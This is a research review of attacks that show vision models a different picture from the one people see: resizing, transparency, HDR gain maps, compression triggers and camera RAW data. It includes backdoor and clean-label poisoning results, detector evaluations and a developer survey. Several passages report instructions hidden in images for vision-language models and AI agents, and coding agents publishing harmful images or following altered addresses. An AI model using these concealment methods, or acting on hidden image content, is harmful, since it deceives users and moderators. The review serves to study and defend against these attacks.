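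Quiring and Rieck trained a small neural network on 40,000 pictures from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel pictures in ten classes. These pictures were too small to need shrinking, so the researchers enlarged them to 256 × 256 pixels and then used TensorFlow's bilinear method to reduce them to 32 × 32 again. The trigger was a black square in the lower left corner.

When 5% of the training images (about 2,000) carried the trigger, a black square, the model assigned the attacker's chosen class to almost every test image with the square. Its accuracy on ordinary test images barely changed. These results are averages over ten target classes. Hiding the square with an image-scaling attack did not reduce the success rate, whether the researchers hid it only in the images submitted to the trained model or in the training images as well.

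Each variant suits a different attacker. A contractor who trains a model for a customer can insert the backdoor openly, but may want to hide the trigger later, when the customer can see the submitted images. An insider who can alter only the training data needs to hide the trigger there. If the trigger is a physical object, such as a sticker on a road sign, the insider can later show it to a camera without an image-scaling attack.

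The experiment was close to a best case for concealment because, at a ratio of exactly 8, TensorFlow's bilinear method reads only one pixel in 64. Quiring and Rieck note that other resizing methods work identically at this ratio. Even so, the hidden square left some unusual noise in its corner. They thought a person would find this hard to detect in a quick check, but did not test it with viewers.

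Even when the trigger is hidden, a careful labeller would notice a picture of a truck labelled "frog". According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), an attacker can avoid this problem, without controlling the labels, by disguising each image that carries a trigger as an image of the target class. In a face recognition example from *Decamouflage* (2020), the training file looks like a photograph of the system's administrator and carries the administrator's name, but after resizing it shows another person in black-framed glasses. The model may then learn to identify anyone in such glasses as the administrator.

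This version requires the attacker to hide a whole picture instead of a small square, so it needs larger changes and more favourable image sizes. Quiring and Rieck's backdoor experiment does not show how well it would work.

### Hidden poison with correct labels

Their second experiment used a form of poisoning that leaves all labels correct. The attacker wants the finished model to misclassify one particular image, for instance to label a certain picture of a dog as a cat. The attacker blends a faint copy of the dog into many pictures of cats and adds them to the training data as cats. Each blended picture is

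*X′* = α*Z* + (1 − α)*X*,

where *Z* is the dog, *X* is a cat picture and α sets the strength of the blend. Quiring and Rieck set α at 0.3. If a pixel has the value 40 in the dog picture and 200 in the cat picture, the blended value is 152.

An image-scaling attack can hide the faint dog that a person would otherwise see in the training pictures, so that it appears only after resizing. A faint dog is easier to hide than a complete replacement picture, because the attacker needs to change each sampled pixel by only 30% of the difference between the two pictures. In the example, the change is 48 grey levels instead of 160. Quiring and Rieck found the result hard to notice even on closer inspection.

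The tests covered 50 random pairs of classes. The success rate rose with the number of poisoned pictures, as in earlier tests of the same poisoning method. Hiding the dog reduced the success rate only slightly.

The researchers then tried two detectors proposed by Xiao and colleagues. Both shrink an image, enlarge it back to its original size and compare the result with the original. One compares the number of pixels at each brightness, and the other compares those pixels' average distance from the centre.

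| Type of tampering | Brightness detector | Colour-scattering detector |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden backdoor trigger | not reliable | not reliable |
| Hidden blend with correct labels | 94.5% detected | 48.2% detected |

The percentages apply when each detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images. The detectors missed the backdoor because the black square covers too little of the picture to affect a comparison of whole images. The blend is harder to see, but it is easier to measure because it slightly changes the entire picture. When Quiring and Rieck matched the hidden picture's brightness values to those of the source, detection of the blend also dropped sharply.

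A detector that finds 94.5% of poisoned images can still leave developers with much work. If 100 images in a collection of 100,000 were poisoned, the detector would find about 95 of them but also flag about 1,000 clean images, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

Neither experiment directly tested denial of engineering effort. Quiring and Rieck designed their attacks to leave the model's general performance intact, so developers would have no poor test score to investigate. An attacker who wanted to waste developers' time would need poisoned training data that visibly damages the model. Xiao and colleagues describe one possible method, which uses images that look like sheep and are labelled "sheep" but show wolves after resizing. They did not train a model on such data.

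Quiring and Rieck also acknowledge that they did not optimise their trigger, a plain square, which partly explains why they had to alter so many images. They say they did not test defences that look for signs of poisoning after resizing. Their paper does not describe any random cropping during training, which could disrupt the hidden content.

### Later tests and current models

The 2023 study by Quiring, Müller and Rieck repeated the backdoor experiment on ImageNet photographs of realistic size, using VGG19 and a black square of 225 pixels, which covers less than half a percent of the resized image. The attacker's class appeared among the model's five most likely labels in about 78% of cases, well below the near-perfect result on CIFAR-10, although differences in the model and the training make a direct comparison difficult. The average PSNR was about 44 dB, far above the 25 dB that marks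 a strong match, but PSNR averages over the whole picture and can be high even when one corner contains a conspicuous patch. The older detectors again did little better than chance, while new ones classified between 76% and 90% of images correctly.

More recent work attacks models that combine vision and language, usually by hiding an instruction in an image that the attacker hopes the model will follow. In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) describe software that adds noise to an image, submits it to the model and adjusts the noise according to the answer. They tested two search methods against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 100 trials each, and report success rates of 87% and 91%. The trials used only 20 images.

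Zeeshan and Satti describe the changes as imperceptible, but they based this on pixel distance and did not test it with viewers. Their average distances convert to a PSNR of about 21 and 23 dB. The largest convert to about 13 and 14 dB, which Quiring and colleagues would have counted as failures. The study also did not test images with the same amount of noise added without regard to the resizer. It therefore does not establish that resizing caused the wrong answers, because the noise alone may have caused them.

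*Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* gives a more careful account of recent models. The researchers used an image generator to work the shapes of words into textured scenes such as dense foliage or woven fabric, rather than altering selected pixels in an existing photograph. An attack succeeded if a model did not report the words at 512 × 512 pixels but reported them after the image was shrunk. The researchers tested 300 images on each of four models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3.5-Plus and Gemini-3-Flash.

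| Size after reduction from 512 × 512 | Scaling ratio | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 8 | 58.75% |
| 128 × 128 | 4 | 17.68% |
| 224 × 224 | 2.3 | 6.85% |
| 336 × 336 | 1.5 | 5.60% |

Few services reduce a whole image to 64 × 64 pixels, so the highest figure applies to an unusual case. The low figures at 224 and 336 pixels are more relevant to common input sizes, but they do not prove that those sizes are safe. Every image started at 512 pixels, so a larger final size also meant a lower ratio. Reducing a 1,792-pixel image to 224 pixels would give a ratio of 8, the same as reducing 512 pixels to 64, but the study did not test this. Neither this study nor *Chameleon* established how current versions of OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow respond to the original attack.

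The researchers also placed the images on web pages and had two AI agents, programs that can click and type for a user, work with those pages. The agent based on Gemini-3-Flash reported the hidden instruction in 68% of cases and the one based on GPT-4o in 30%. The agents took an action that served the attacker in only 4.0% and 3.7% of cases, respectively, compared with 2.3% and 1.7% in the baseline runs. Each agent was tested on 300 cases, so the differences amount to five and six cases.

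## Laboratory attacks through transparency, HDR, compression and camera processing

An attacker can show a person one picture and a model another without exploiting image resizing. Image files can carry extra data, such as transparency values, that some programs apply and others ignore. Attackers can also exploit compression and camera processing, because both change pixel values before a model receives them.

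### Transparency

On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a pixel with stored brightness *c* and alpha value (opacity) α, on a background of brightness *b*, appears as

α*c* + (1 − α)*b*.

A nearly black pixel (*c* = 0.1) with an alpha value of 0.2 therefore looks light grey (0.82) on a white page. If a model's software discards the alpha value, the model receives the nearly black pixel.

In *AlphaDog*, Xia and Chen (2025) stored one greyscale picture in the colour values and set the alpha values so that image viewers displayed another. They read the image-loading code of 80 open-source vision models and sent test files to 20 commercial services. Of the 100 systems, 98 discarded the alpha values. The other two, Google's Bard and Google Cloud Vision, placed the picture on a black or white background. TensorFlow and Pillow can keep the alpha values, but programmers who used them usually kept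 only the three colour channels.

Xia and Chen made 6,500 attack images, including 500 for systems that add a background. The attack succeeded every time on systems that accepted the file format. This is unsurprising, because each model received an ordinary picture, such as one of a dog, and labelled it correctly. The more useful finding is that many systems discarded the alpha values.

The attack has tighter visual limits than its success rate suggests. One alpha value applies to all three colour channels, so an attacker can change a pixel's brightness but not its hue. The method therefore works only on greyscale pictures and on grey areas of colour pictures, such as the number on a speed limit sign. On a white page, transparency can only lighten a pixel, so the hidden picture must be darker than the visible one at every point. Windows 10 Photos and macOS Preview use grey backgrounds, which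 can reveal traces of the hidden picture unless it is very dark. Xia and Chen found no way to make a file look right on both white and black backgrounds, which they say could matter in Apple's iPhone Photos app.

All twenty participants identified the intended visible picture and noticed nothing odd. On grey backgrounds, the mean squared difference from the intended picture stayed below 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale. Xia and Chen take this as further evidence of concealment, but a value close to 0.08 would mean a PSNR of about 11 dB. Quiring and colleagues counted any resizing attack under 15 dB as a failure. Part of the mean squared difference may be a harmless change in overall brightness.

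Xia and Chen give one face recognition example. Amazon's image recognition service, Rekognition, identified the person in a file as Barack Obama with 99.9% confidence, although a web browser displayed the file as a greyscale photograph of Joe Biden. Rekognition was naming a public figure in an uploaded file, not comparing a live person with an enrolled template, so the example is weak evidence about systems that unlock phones or doors.

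Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels*, retested the attack on newer systems, using 100 files that displayed sexual content to people but had harmless colour values. Eight of nine vision-language models flagged every file, while Grok 4.7 missed them all. Most current models therefore seem to take transparency into account. But five of six dedicated moderation services missed every file, and only Tencent's caught them all.

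A developer can find out how a system handles transparency by submitting a fully transparent picture whose stored colour is red. If the model's output is red, the software discards the alpha values, and if it is white or black, the software adds a background.

Xia and Chen also built a detector that blends each file with 256 shades of grey and compares the spread of brightness in each result with that of the stored colours. In an attack file, the dark hidden picture and the lighter visible one barely overlap in brightness. The detector correctly classified all 1,000 attack images and 1,000 clean ones in a test. Xia and Chen argue that no attacker can evade it, because overlapping brightness would expose the hidden picture. That argument is not conclusive, because concealment on a white page requires the hidden picture to be darker than the visible one at each point, and two well-matched pictures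 could satisfy this even if their overall brightness ranges overlapped. The detector was tested only on random pairs. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025) extends the attack from still images to video.

### HDR gain maps

High dynamic range (HDR) photographs contain brighter highlights than an ordinary screen can display. To keep the files usable everywhere, many phones save an ordinary base image together with a gain map, a second image that sets how much an HDR viewer should brighten or darken each pixel. Leaving out some small constants, the viewer displays

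*B* · 2^(*w* · *g*),

where *B* is the base value and *g* the gain. The weight *w* runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how far the screen can exceed ordinary white at that moment. In a normal photograph, a gain of 1 might double the brightness of a sunlit cloud. But the calculation does not force the two versions to show the same scene, and software without support for gain maps reads only the base image.

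Shen and colleagues used gain maps to put two unrelated colour pictures in one JPEG file, one as the base image and the other as the HDR version. A gain map can hold separate values for red, green and blue, so the method is not limited to greyscale as transparency attacks are. The attacker does not need to query the model or know how it works. Across 400 test images, the HDR version matched the intended picture with an average PSNR of 43 dB, and the base image was always identical to the chosen one.

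The person's screen is less predictable, because a screen with too little spare brightness applies only part of the gain and mixes the two pictures. At the default setting of the researchers' Apple display, files that needed little spare brightness kept their 43 dB, while files that needed more fell to about 14 dB. Ten participants with HDR devices compared 20 pairs of pictures. None noticed anything wrong with the files that needed little spare brightness, but all ten reported odd transitions in those that needed more.

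For the moderation test, Shen and colleagues chose 100 sexual images that all six commercial services flagged when the content was not hidden, and all nine vision-language models flagged them too. When the same content was visible only in the HDR version, the services and models missed all 100. The colour files all shared one harmless base image, so a system that ignores gain maps would have processed the same picture 100 times. The result is therefore strong evidence that these systems ignored the gain map, but it does not represent 100 independent successes.

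The researchers then gave five AI agents two kinds of task, with 120 cases of each. In the first, the agent had to choose and publish images suitable for a general audience, for example in a newsletter. In the second, the user asked the agent to act on information in an image, such as by sending a document to the address it showed, but the base image contained a different address or other altered details.

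| Agent | Published a harmful image | Took the attacker's action |
|---|---|---|
| Codex (OpenAI) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 98.3% | 100% |
| ZCode (Z.ai) | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi Code (Moonshot AI) | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 31.7% | 95% |

These rates are far above the roughly 4% of cases in which web agents acted on instructions hidden by resizing, probably because the agents here had no suspicious instruction to reject. They carried out the user's request correctly, but with false information. Several agents rechecked the images but usually examined the base image again. In two cases, Claude Code noticed that a file was unusually large, inspected the gain map and found the hidden content.

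DeepSeek's agent resisted most of the publishing attacks by repeatedly examining the images and their metadata. This took an average of 42 tool calls and 7.8 minutes per task, while the other agents used 8 to 11 calls and about a minute.

The attack fails if a platform removes the gain map or the viewer has a screen without HDR. A platform that wants to keep HDR could check both the standard and HDR versions for harmful content, but two harmless versions may still show different addresses or prices. Shen and colleagues therefore built a detector that compares the structure and colour of the two versions while ignoring normal differences in brightness. It caught all 600 attack files and wrongly flagged one of 134 genuine phone photographs. When they tried to evade it by changing a few characters of text, they succeeded in one of 100 cases.

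### Compression and scaling as triggers

Preprocessing can also conceal an adversarial example. In *CAA*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed images for systems in which one program checks incoming files and another model uses them. The checking program labels the image correctly, but the second model mislabels it after JPEG compression or resizing. The image looks ordinary to people both before and after this processing.

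The attack combines two sets of small changes to an image. Coarse changes push a model towards an error, and fine changes cancel that effect. JPEG compression and resizing remove much of the fine detail, leaving the coarse changes to mislead the model.

In the standard version, no pixel changes by more than 16 of 255 grey levels. Changes that small cannot turn a sheep into a wolf through ordinary resizing, so the attack depends on the model making a mistake. In a plain resizing attack, the attacker needs to know the resizer but can ignore the model. Here the attacker needs only a rough idea of the preprocessing, because Zou and colleagues varied the compression and image size while designing the changes. But the attacker has to design them on a substitute model, and they work only if the real model makes the same kind of error.

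The attacker also gives up control over the result. Zou and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success. That may be enough to get an image past a filter, but an impostor trying to match a particular enrolled face would need a targeted attack.

The researchers tested 22 target models on one photograph from each ImageNet class. Against models trained to resist adversarial examples, the average success rate after preprocessing was 96.3%. The disguise was less reliable, as checking models with ordinary training correctly labelled a little over 63% of the attack images on average. An image has to pass the check and then fool the second model, so the overall success rate cannot exceed the checker's pass rate. The pass rate was above 97% when the checker was the same model the attacker had used as a substitute.

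Improving the disguise slightly weakened the attack. Without a disguise, 92.8% of images fooled the target models but only 7.2% passed the check. After ten rounds of calculation to add the disguise, 91.6% fooled the models and 37.2% passed the check. The full method used 100 rounds.

A safe resizer does not prevent this attack. Success rates stayed high across four resizing methods, including area averaging. Averaging removes fine detail, so it also removes the changes that kept the image harmless. The attack also caused errors in image recognition services from Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, more often than six other attacks did.

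If the target system neither compresses nor resizes the file, the attack stays inactive. The attacker can compress or resize the image beforehand, but the result is an ordinary adversarial example that the first check may catch.

The scenario depends heavily on Zou and colleagues' assumption that the first check examines the file before any compression or resizing. Many classifiers that could perform this check resize their own input. An operator can remove the benefit of the disguise by checking the same pixels that the second model will receive, although this would not correct that model's underlying error.

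### Camera processing

A camera turns unprocessed sensor data, called RAW data, into a photograph. In *Adversarial RAW*, Li and Chen (2022) altered this data so that the camera's processing would produce the attack image for an image-scaling attack.

Li and Chen first attacked two simple processing programs whose calculations they knew. They then treated OpenISP, a more complex program, as if they did not know its calculations, and trained a neural network on pairs of RAW inputs and finished images to imitate it. Every altered file produced the attacker's label with both nearest-neighbour and bicubic resizing.

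As in the resizing studies, this 100% rate covers only the output condition. For concealment, Li and Chen set a limit on the numerical difference between the original and altered RAW data. With nearest-neighbour resizing, the average difference stayed within the limit for all five target images, but with bicubic resizing it exceeded the limit for two of them. Applying an average or median filter to the RAW data reduced the success rate to zero, although the attack files were not designed to survive filtering.

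The larger obstacle is access, because the attacker has to change the data after the sensor records it and before the processor reads it. Someone who can do that could usually replace the whole picture. Kühr and colleagues found one paper on injecting false image data in this way, at the connection between a vehicle camera and its processing device.

An outsider can more easily change what the camera records. Kühr and colleagues divide vehicle image processing into four layers: the physical world, the sensor, data preparation and the application. Of the 42 security papers they reviewed, 29 concern the first two layers. The attacks include stickers, projected images, lasers that blind the camera, sound that disturbs a moving lens, and timed light that creates stripes in the image because many sensors read it line by line. Only five papers concern the image signal processor.

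Controlling a scene is much harder than controlling a file because the lens, sensor and camera processing all alter the exact pixel values that a resizing attack needs. A change in distance can also disrupt the attack. Suppose a pattern fills 1,600 pixels across the image and the car moves until the pattern appears 1% larger. Its edges shift outwards by about 8 pixels, which is more than the gap between samples when the picture shrinks to 224 pixels, so the attack no longer matches the sampling grid.

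Aliasing can still occur in the sensor. One paper in the review describes an attack that uses the false patterns produced when fine lines in a scene meet the sensor's grid of light-sensitive elements. These patterns can disrupt classification. Other researchers have made printed and three-dimensional objects that models misclassify from several angles. These are adversarial examples and do not make the camera record a second picture chosen by the attacker. An attacker who controls only the scene cannot use transparency or gain maps, because the camera writes those parts of the file.

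### Knowledge, access and repair

Transparency and gain-map attacks are the easiest for an attacker who can upload a file. Camouflaged adversarial examples need similar access, but they work only if a model the attacker does not know makes a mistake. RAW attacks need access that few outsiders have. The repairs in the table are inferred from how each attack works, and the researchers did not test all of them.

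| Step | Where the difference arises | What the attacker needs to know | Access needed | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A person sees the blended picture; the model receives the stored colours | How the system treats alpha values, and the viewer's likely background | An upload that accepts transparent files | Easy: blend once and use that copy everywhere |
| HDR gain map | A person sees the HDR version; the model receives the base image | That the system ignores the gain map but keeps it in the file | An upload that preserves the gain map | Easy without HDR; otherwise compare the two versions |
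| Compression or scaling as a trigger | A checker reads the original file; the second model receives the processed one | A substitute model that makes similar errors, and the general type of preprocessing | An upload that passes a check before processing | Moving the check is easy; preventing the model's error is hard |
| Camera processing | A person sees the full-size photograph; the model receives the resized one | The resizer, and the camera's processing or many examples of its results | RAW data inside the device or on its connection | Safe resizing weakens the disguise; protecting the data may require changes to the device |

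A service can block both the transparency and gain map attacks by converting every upload to an ordinary opaque image, then checking and publishing that converted copy. If it publishes the original instead, people with HDR screens will still see the attacker's picture. The agents in Shen and colleagues' publishing tests made a similar mistake when they judged the base image and then published the original file with its gain map intact.

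## A survey of developers: would they notice, and how much work would be lost?

An attacker who wants to waste a development team's time can hide the wrong pictures in its training data. If some of the pictures labelled "dog" turn into pictures of cats when resized, the model's accuracy falls without any error message. The developers may then change the network or its settings and retrain it, while the fault remains in the data. This denial of engineering effort resembles a denial-of-service attack, but it uses up working hours instead of server capacity.

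This attack has to damage the model visibly, unlike a backdoor. A few wrong labels in a large dataset would probably do little harm, so the attacker has to alter many files, and each altered file gives someone another chance to notice.

### The survey

Kelly and colleagues tested whether people with some training in the field would notice an attack. They recruited students, staff and faculty through departmental mailing lists and in classes. In an anonymous online questionnaire, respondents imagined having to find out why a ResNet model was bad at telling cats from dogs. They received a description of the model's layers and a selection of training images, and learned that the model had the same starting weights as a coworker's. They then ranked four explanations and gave their reasons. Up to this point, the questionnaire had not mentioned an attack.

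Every training image respondents saw at this stage contained an image-scaling attack. The researchers deliberately made the attacks easy to notice by pairing contrasting pictures and exaggerating the changes, which left visible dots.

Of 129 responses, 78 met the study's requirements. Two of these 78 respondents wrote that someone had tampered with the images, and five more wrote that image noise might have caused errors, for a total of 9%. Others blamed sampling bias or wrote that "the dogs had too many cat features". Kelly and colleagues count this last answer as a failure to notice the attack, but a respondent who wrote it may have seen traces of the hidden cat.

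The questionnaire then explained the attack. Afterwards, 38 respondents (48.72%) said they had considered an attack during the first part, although only 21.79% had known about image-scaling or similar attacks. Two had mentioned tampering in their written explanations. Some may have considered an attack and rejected it, and others may have remembered their thinking differently once they knew the answer. The written explanations are better evidence of what developers would tell their colleagues, because respondents gave them before the questionnaire described the attack.

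Finally, respondents took a quiz with three attacked and four benign images. They marked attacked images as attacked 57.29% of the time and benign images as attacked 37.11% of the time. Both figures are averages over images, so the share of people who found all three attacked images may have been much lower than 57%. The percentages are consistent with 64 people answering, which suggests that some of the 78 respondents skipped the quiz. People who had just learned about the attack found more of the attacked images than those who already knew about it, but they also mistook more benign images for attacked ones.

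### Cleaning a dataset by eye

Cleaning a dataset by eye would be very wasteful at these error rates. Suppose an attacker has altered 100 of a team's 10,000 training images, and the team removes every image that looks suspicious. At the quiz's average rates, the result would be as follows.

| | Attacked | Benign | Total | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 57 | 3,674 | 3,731 | 1.5% |
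| Kept | 43 | 6,226 | 6,269 | 0.7% |
| All images | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 | 1.0% |

The team would throw away more than a third of its good images and still keep 43 attacked ones. Reviewers were only about 1.5 times as likely to mark an attacked image as a benign one (57.29% against 37.11%), so a mark is weak evidence of an attack when attacked images are rare. Requiring two reviewers to agree would not help much. If the reviewers' errors were independent, this rule would remove about 33 attacked images and 1,363 good ones.

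The calculation may exaggerate the waste. Three of the seven images in the quiz were attacked, and reviewers who knew that only one in a hundred was would probably mark a smaller share than respondents did. They would discard fewer good images but probably also miss more attacked ones. However, a careful attacker would choose better-matched pairs than the survey used, which should make the attacked images harder to recognise.

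### From the survey to a workplace

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the attack would be effective in a workplace. An earlier poster by Kelly, Flannery and Chamon Garcia, *Social Engineering meets Image Scaling Attacks*, reached the opposite conclusion, using data from what appears to be an earlier stage of the same survey. That stage had 65 qualifying responses and the same two and five detections, a rate of about 11%. They argue that this rate is too high for the attack to work against larger teams and describe the threat as "relatively low".

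The disagreement is about teams, which the survey did not test. If each developer notices the attack with probability *q*, independently of the others, at least one person in a team of *n* notices with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. With *q* at 9%, that is about 38% for five people and 61% for ten. Counting only the two respondents who named tampering lowers *q* to 2.6% and the team figures to 12% and 23%. Colleagues who look at the same few files and share the same assumptions are not independent, so the true chance may be lower. But a team has weeks to look, and one person's suspicion may prompt everyone to check.

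The respondents were also unlike most professional teams. They averaged 3.29 years of experience in computer science but 0.38 years in industry. They could not run the code, retrain the model or open the resized images, and they had no deadline or budget at stake. An experienced engineer with access to the whole system would have more ways to find the fault. The conspicuous attacks bias the result in the other direction by being easier to notice, yet most respondents still missed them.

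The rankings are less favourable to the attacker than the detection rate. Respondents gave the training images a mean rank of 1.78, where 1 is the most likely cause, ahead of the settings used in training (2.11), the choice of model (2.36) and no fault at all (3.59). Most of them would therefore have started their search in the right place, with the training images, contrary to the common assumption that a team would rebuild its network without suspecting the data. They could still have lost time there, for example by collecting more images to correct a sampling bias that did not exist.

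A developer who looked at the resized images would see cats labelled "dog". This check works only on the pixels that the training program passes to the model, because an image viewer may shrink the file by another method and still show a dog. The developer needs to check only a random sample. If an attacker has altered 1% of a large dataset, a sample of 300 resized images has about a 95% chance of including at least one altered image. If the attacker has altered 10%, a sample of 29 gives the same chance. The cause is therefore easier to find when an attacker alters enough files to damage the model visibly.

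In a support thread titled *ImageDataGenerator loaded images lost lots of features*, a developer described finding an accidental fault by comparing pictures from a TensorFlow loading tool with the same images resized in OpenCV. The loaded versions had lost detail. Another user pointed out that the tool used nearest-neighbour resizing by default.

An insider who wants to disrupt colleagues' work has simpler options. Wang and Jin's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering, seeks US$1.1m* reports that the company, which owns TikTok, accused a former intern of altering code to disrupt model training and sought 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). In October 2026, IT之家's *挑战李飞飞*, a Chinese news report that relays an interview with Bloomberg, said that a court had found the intern in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit his wages. He admitted only to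 shutting down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. The case did not involve disguised images, but it shows that disputes over disrupted training work reach the courts.

### How long accidental faults go unnoticed

Neither the survey nor the poster measured how many hours of work developers would lose to an attack. Accidental preprocessing faults are a rough comparison, because they also give the model the wrong pixels while the program runs normally.

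In the most detailed account, published on HackerNoon in 2018, a developer at Let's Enhance, a service that enlarges images, describes losing 60 days to a resizing function in TensorFlow. The developer had rewritten the company's code, and the new model could not match results from four months earlier. Its output was sometimes good, and the images looked fine on a monitoring screen, so the developer assumed that preprocessing was sound. The developer tried three ways of defining the network and several versions of TensorFlow and of NVIDIA's CUDA software, and even looked for defects in the graphics card's memory. Each attempt took days of retraining. The developer finally laid an input image over its target in Photoshop and saw that the resizer had shifted the picture by one pixel. With a different library, the model worked the next day. In a 2019 comment copied on Lightrun's *sp.ndimage.zoom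 / tf.image.resize_images alternative*, a contributor to JAX, another machine-learning library, confirmed that TensorFlow's bilinear resizing used to have such faults.

This developer did look at the images, but a one-pixel shift is much harder to see than a cat labelled "dog". People are also more likely to write about a bug that took 60 days to find than one that took an afternoon, so this case shows that a search can take that long but shouldn't be treated as typical.

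Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, collected 88 silent training errors, which are faults that spoil a model or slow its training without stopping the program. In one, a user's code resized images to 1024 × 1024 pixels instead of 224 × 224, about 21 times as many pixels as intended. The usual measures of progress changed as they would in a healthy run, and the main symptom was slow training, which a developer could easily take for normal. Another error affected BLOOM-176B, a large language model trained on 384 graphics processors for three and a half months. The error went unnoticed for 10 days, and dealing with the damage took another nine. It was in the software that updates the model's weights, not in preprocessing, so it gives only some idea of how much time silent errors in general can waste.

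The collection contains only errors whose cause someone eventually found, so it omits any that developers never discovered. According to Jiang and colleagues, developers often adjust settings and rerun training when the cause of the error lies elsewhere. Denial of engineering effort depends on this behaviour.

Data problems in general can last much longer. Sambasivan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 53 AI practitioners in fields where errors have serious consequences, and 92% had experienced "data cascades", in which a problem with data causes further harm downstream. The study describes these problems as invisible and delayed but often avoidable. An Analytics India Magazine article on the study reports that small deviations, such as those from a drop of oil or water, can go unnoticed for two to three years. Neither figure is specific to resizing, and the longer delays concern models that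 already seemed to work, whereas a model that fails its first test would attract attention much sooner.

Developers overlook preprocessing faults partly because the resulting loss of accuracy can be small. In tests for *MLModelScope* (2020), leaving out the central crop changed the accuracy of well-known classifiers by 1.45% to 7.5%. *ML-EXray* (2021) lists mismatched resizing functions, swapped colour channels, wrong normalisation and rotated input among the common bugs in deployed models. *SysNoise* (2023) reports that even changing the JPEG decoder between training and use can lower accuracy. A team that expects some loss when it moves a model to a new system may accept a drop of a few points without looking for a fault.

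Larger errors can also have a plausible innocent explanation. *Cross-Device Transfer of a Hospital-Trained Fetal Head Circumference Model* (2026) tested a model trained on hospital ultrasound images with pictures from a cheap handheld probe. With the same images and models, the average error in head circumference was 49.45 mm when software stretched the pictures to the model's input shape and 16.59 mm when it preserved their proportions and padded the edges. Researchers who tried only the first method might have blamed the probe for an error that came largely from resizing. A large gap remained even with the best preprocessing, so the probe's pictures did cause some of the problem, and a team that finds one real cause may stop looking for a second.

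A fault in shared code can mislead a whole field. *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) examined software for the Fréchet Inception Distance, a widely used score of how closely generated images resemble real ones. The PyTorch and TensorFlow versions both shrank images with a fixed-width kernel, which caused aliasing, but their results differed. When researchers compared scores from the two versions, part of the difference therefore came from the resizing.

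These accidents differ from an attack because a faulty resizer usually affects every image, so a developer can find the fault by examining a single one closely. An attacker can leave most images untouched, so a developer who opens only a few may see nothing wrong. But an image-scaling attack makes each altered image completely wrong after resizing, so a developer who opens one of these resized images is very unlikely to miss it.

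Tools for finding silent errors may not shorten the search. Jiang and colleagues built TrainCheck, which learns rules from healthy training programs and reports when a new program breaks one. One such rule is that copies of the same weights on different processors should stay equal. TrainCheck detected 18 of 20 reproduced errors within one training step. It may miss a poisoned file, however, because the fault is in the data and a program that resizes the file correctly may break no rule. In a March 2026 talk, *Beyond Loss and Accuracy*, Jiang and Huang still described the monitoring of training as lagging behind its importance.

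AI agents may reduce the work of finding the cause. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on Claude Opus 5.5 with vision models that might contain an unknown fault, such as reversed colour channels or rotated input. The agent could run each model on only a limited number of images. It repaired 123 of 162 faulty models and altered none of the 21 sound ones, although on one type of model it missed faults that lowered accuracy by one to three points. Every fault in the test could be corrected exactly or almost exactly by a known change to the model's weights. Li and colleagues did not test poisoned training data, which has no such remedy because the model never learned from the correct images. An agent might still find the cause by inspecting the resized files, but the team would then have to remove the altered images and train the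 model again.

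## Tests on services in operation

An outsider testing a commercial service has to infer how it resizes images from its answers alone, whereas a developer can open the resized files. Researchers inferred resizing methods this way in 2019 for services that label photographs, and in 2025 for AI assistants that can act for their users.

### Four cloud services in 2019

Xiao and colleagues tested image recognition services from Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Tencent and Aliyun, the cloud business of Alibaba. They assumed that each service shrank images to a square with sides between 201 and 300 pixels, as most common classifiers of the time required. They also assumed nearest-neighbour, bilinear or bicubic resizing from either OpenCV or Pillow. The 100 sizes, two libraries and three methods gave 600 combinations to try.

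Each probe image tested four combinations at once. The researchers hid a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat in separate regions of a blank white picture. Each animal became recognisable only if the service used one particular combination of size, library and method, so an answer of "zebra" pointed to the zebra's combination. The whole search needed 150 probe images and took a few minutes at most.

The table shows the settings that Xiao and colleagues inferred, and each service's answer to a sample image with a hidden wolf.

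| Service | Inferred size | Inferred method | Answer to the sample image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 227 × 227 | OpenCV, bilinear | "wolf", 98% |
| Baidu | 256 × 256 | OpenCV, bicubic | "Grey Wolf", 94% |
| Aliyun | 224 × 224 | OpenCV, bilinear | "Grey Wolf", 49%; "White Wolf", 30% |
| Tencent | 224 × 224 | OpenCV, bilinear | "Grey Wolf", 88% |

For a larger test, they collected 935 photographs in 17 categories, cropped each to 800 × 600 pixels and hid the same picture of a sheep in all of them. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most confident label for every attack image. None of the 17 categories included sheep or similar animals, so the hidden picture is the only plausible source of these labels.

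Azure returned a description and a list of tags instead of a single label, so the researchers recorded its confidence in the tag "sheep". More than 60% of the images received that tag with a confidence above 0.9. Some of the others may have received it with lower confidence, so they should not all be counted as failures.

These figures cover only the output condition. Xiao and colleagues did not ask anyone to look at the 935 files, and the image sizes made the sheep hard to hide. Shrinking 800 × 600 pixels to 224 × 224 gives scaling ratios of about 3.6 and 2.7. Participants in Quiring and colleagues' study missed most attacks only at ratios above 5. At these image sizes, a bilinear resizer with a fixed kernel width of 2 uses up to 42% of the pixels, and the bicubic method that Baidu was inferred to use would have used nearly all of them. An attentive viewer might therefore have noticed traces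 of the sheep in many of the files.

The test also used only one hidden picture, a clear, centred image of a sheep. The attack worked with hundreds of different cover images, but a less distinctive target might have produced weaker results.

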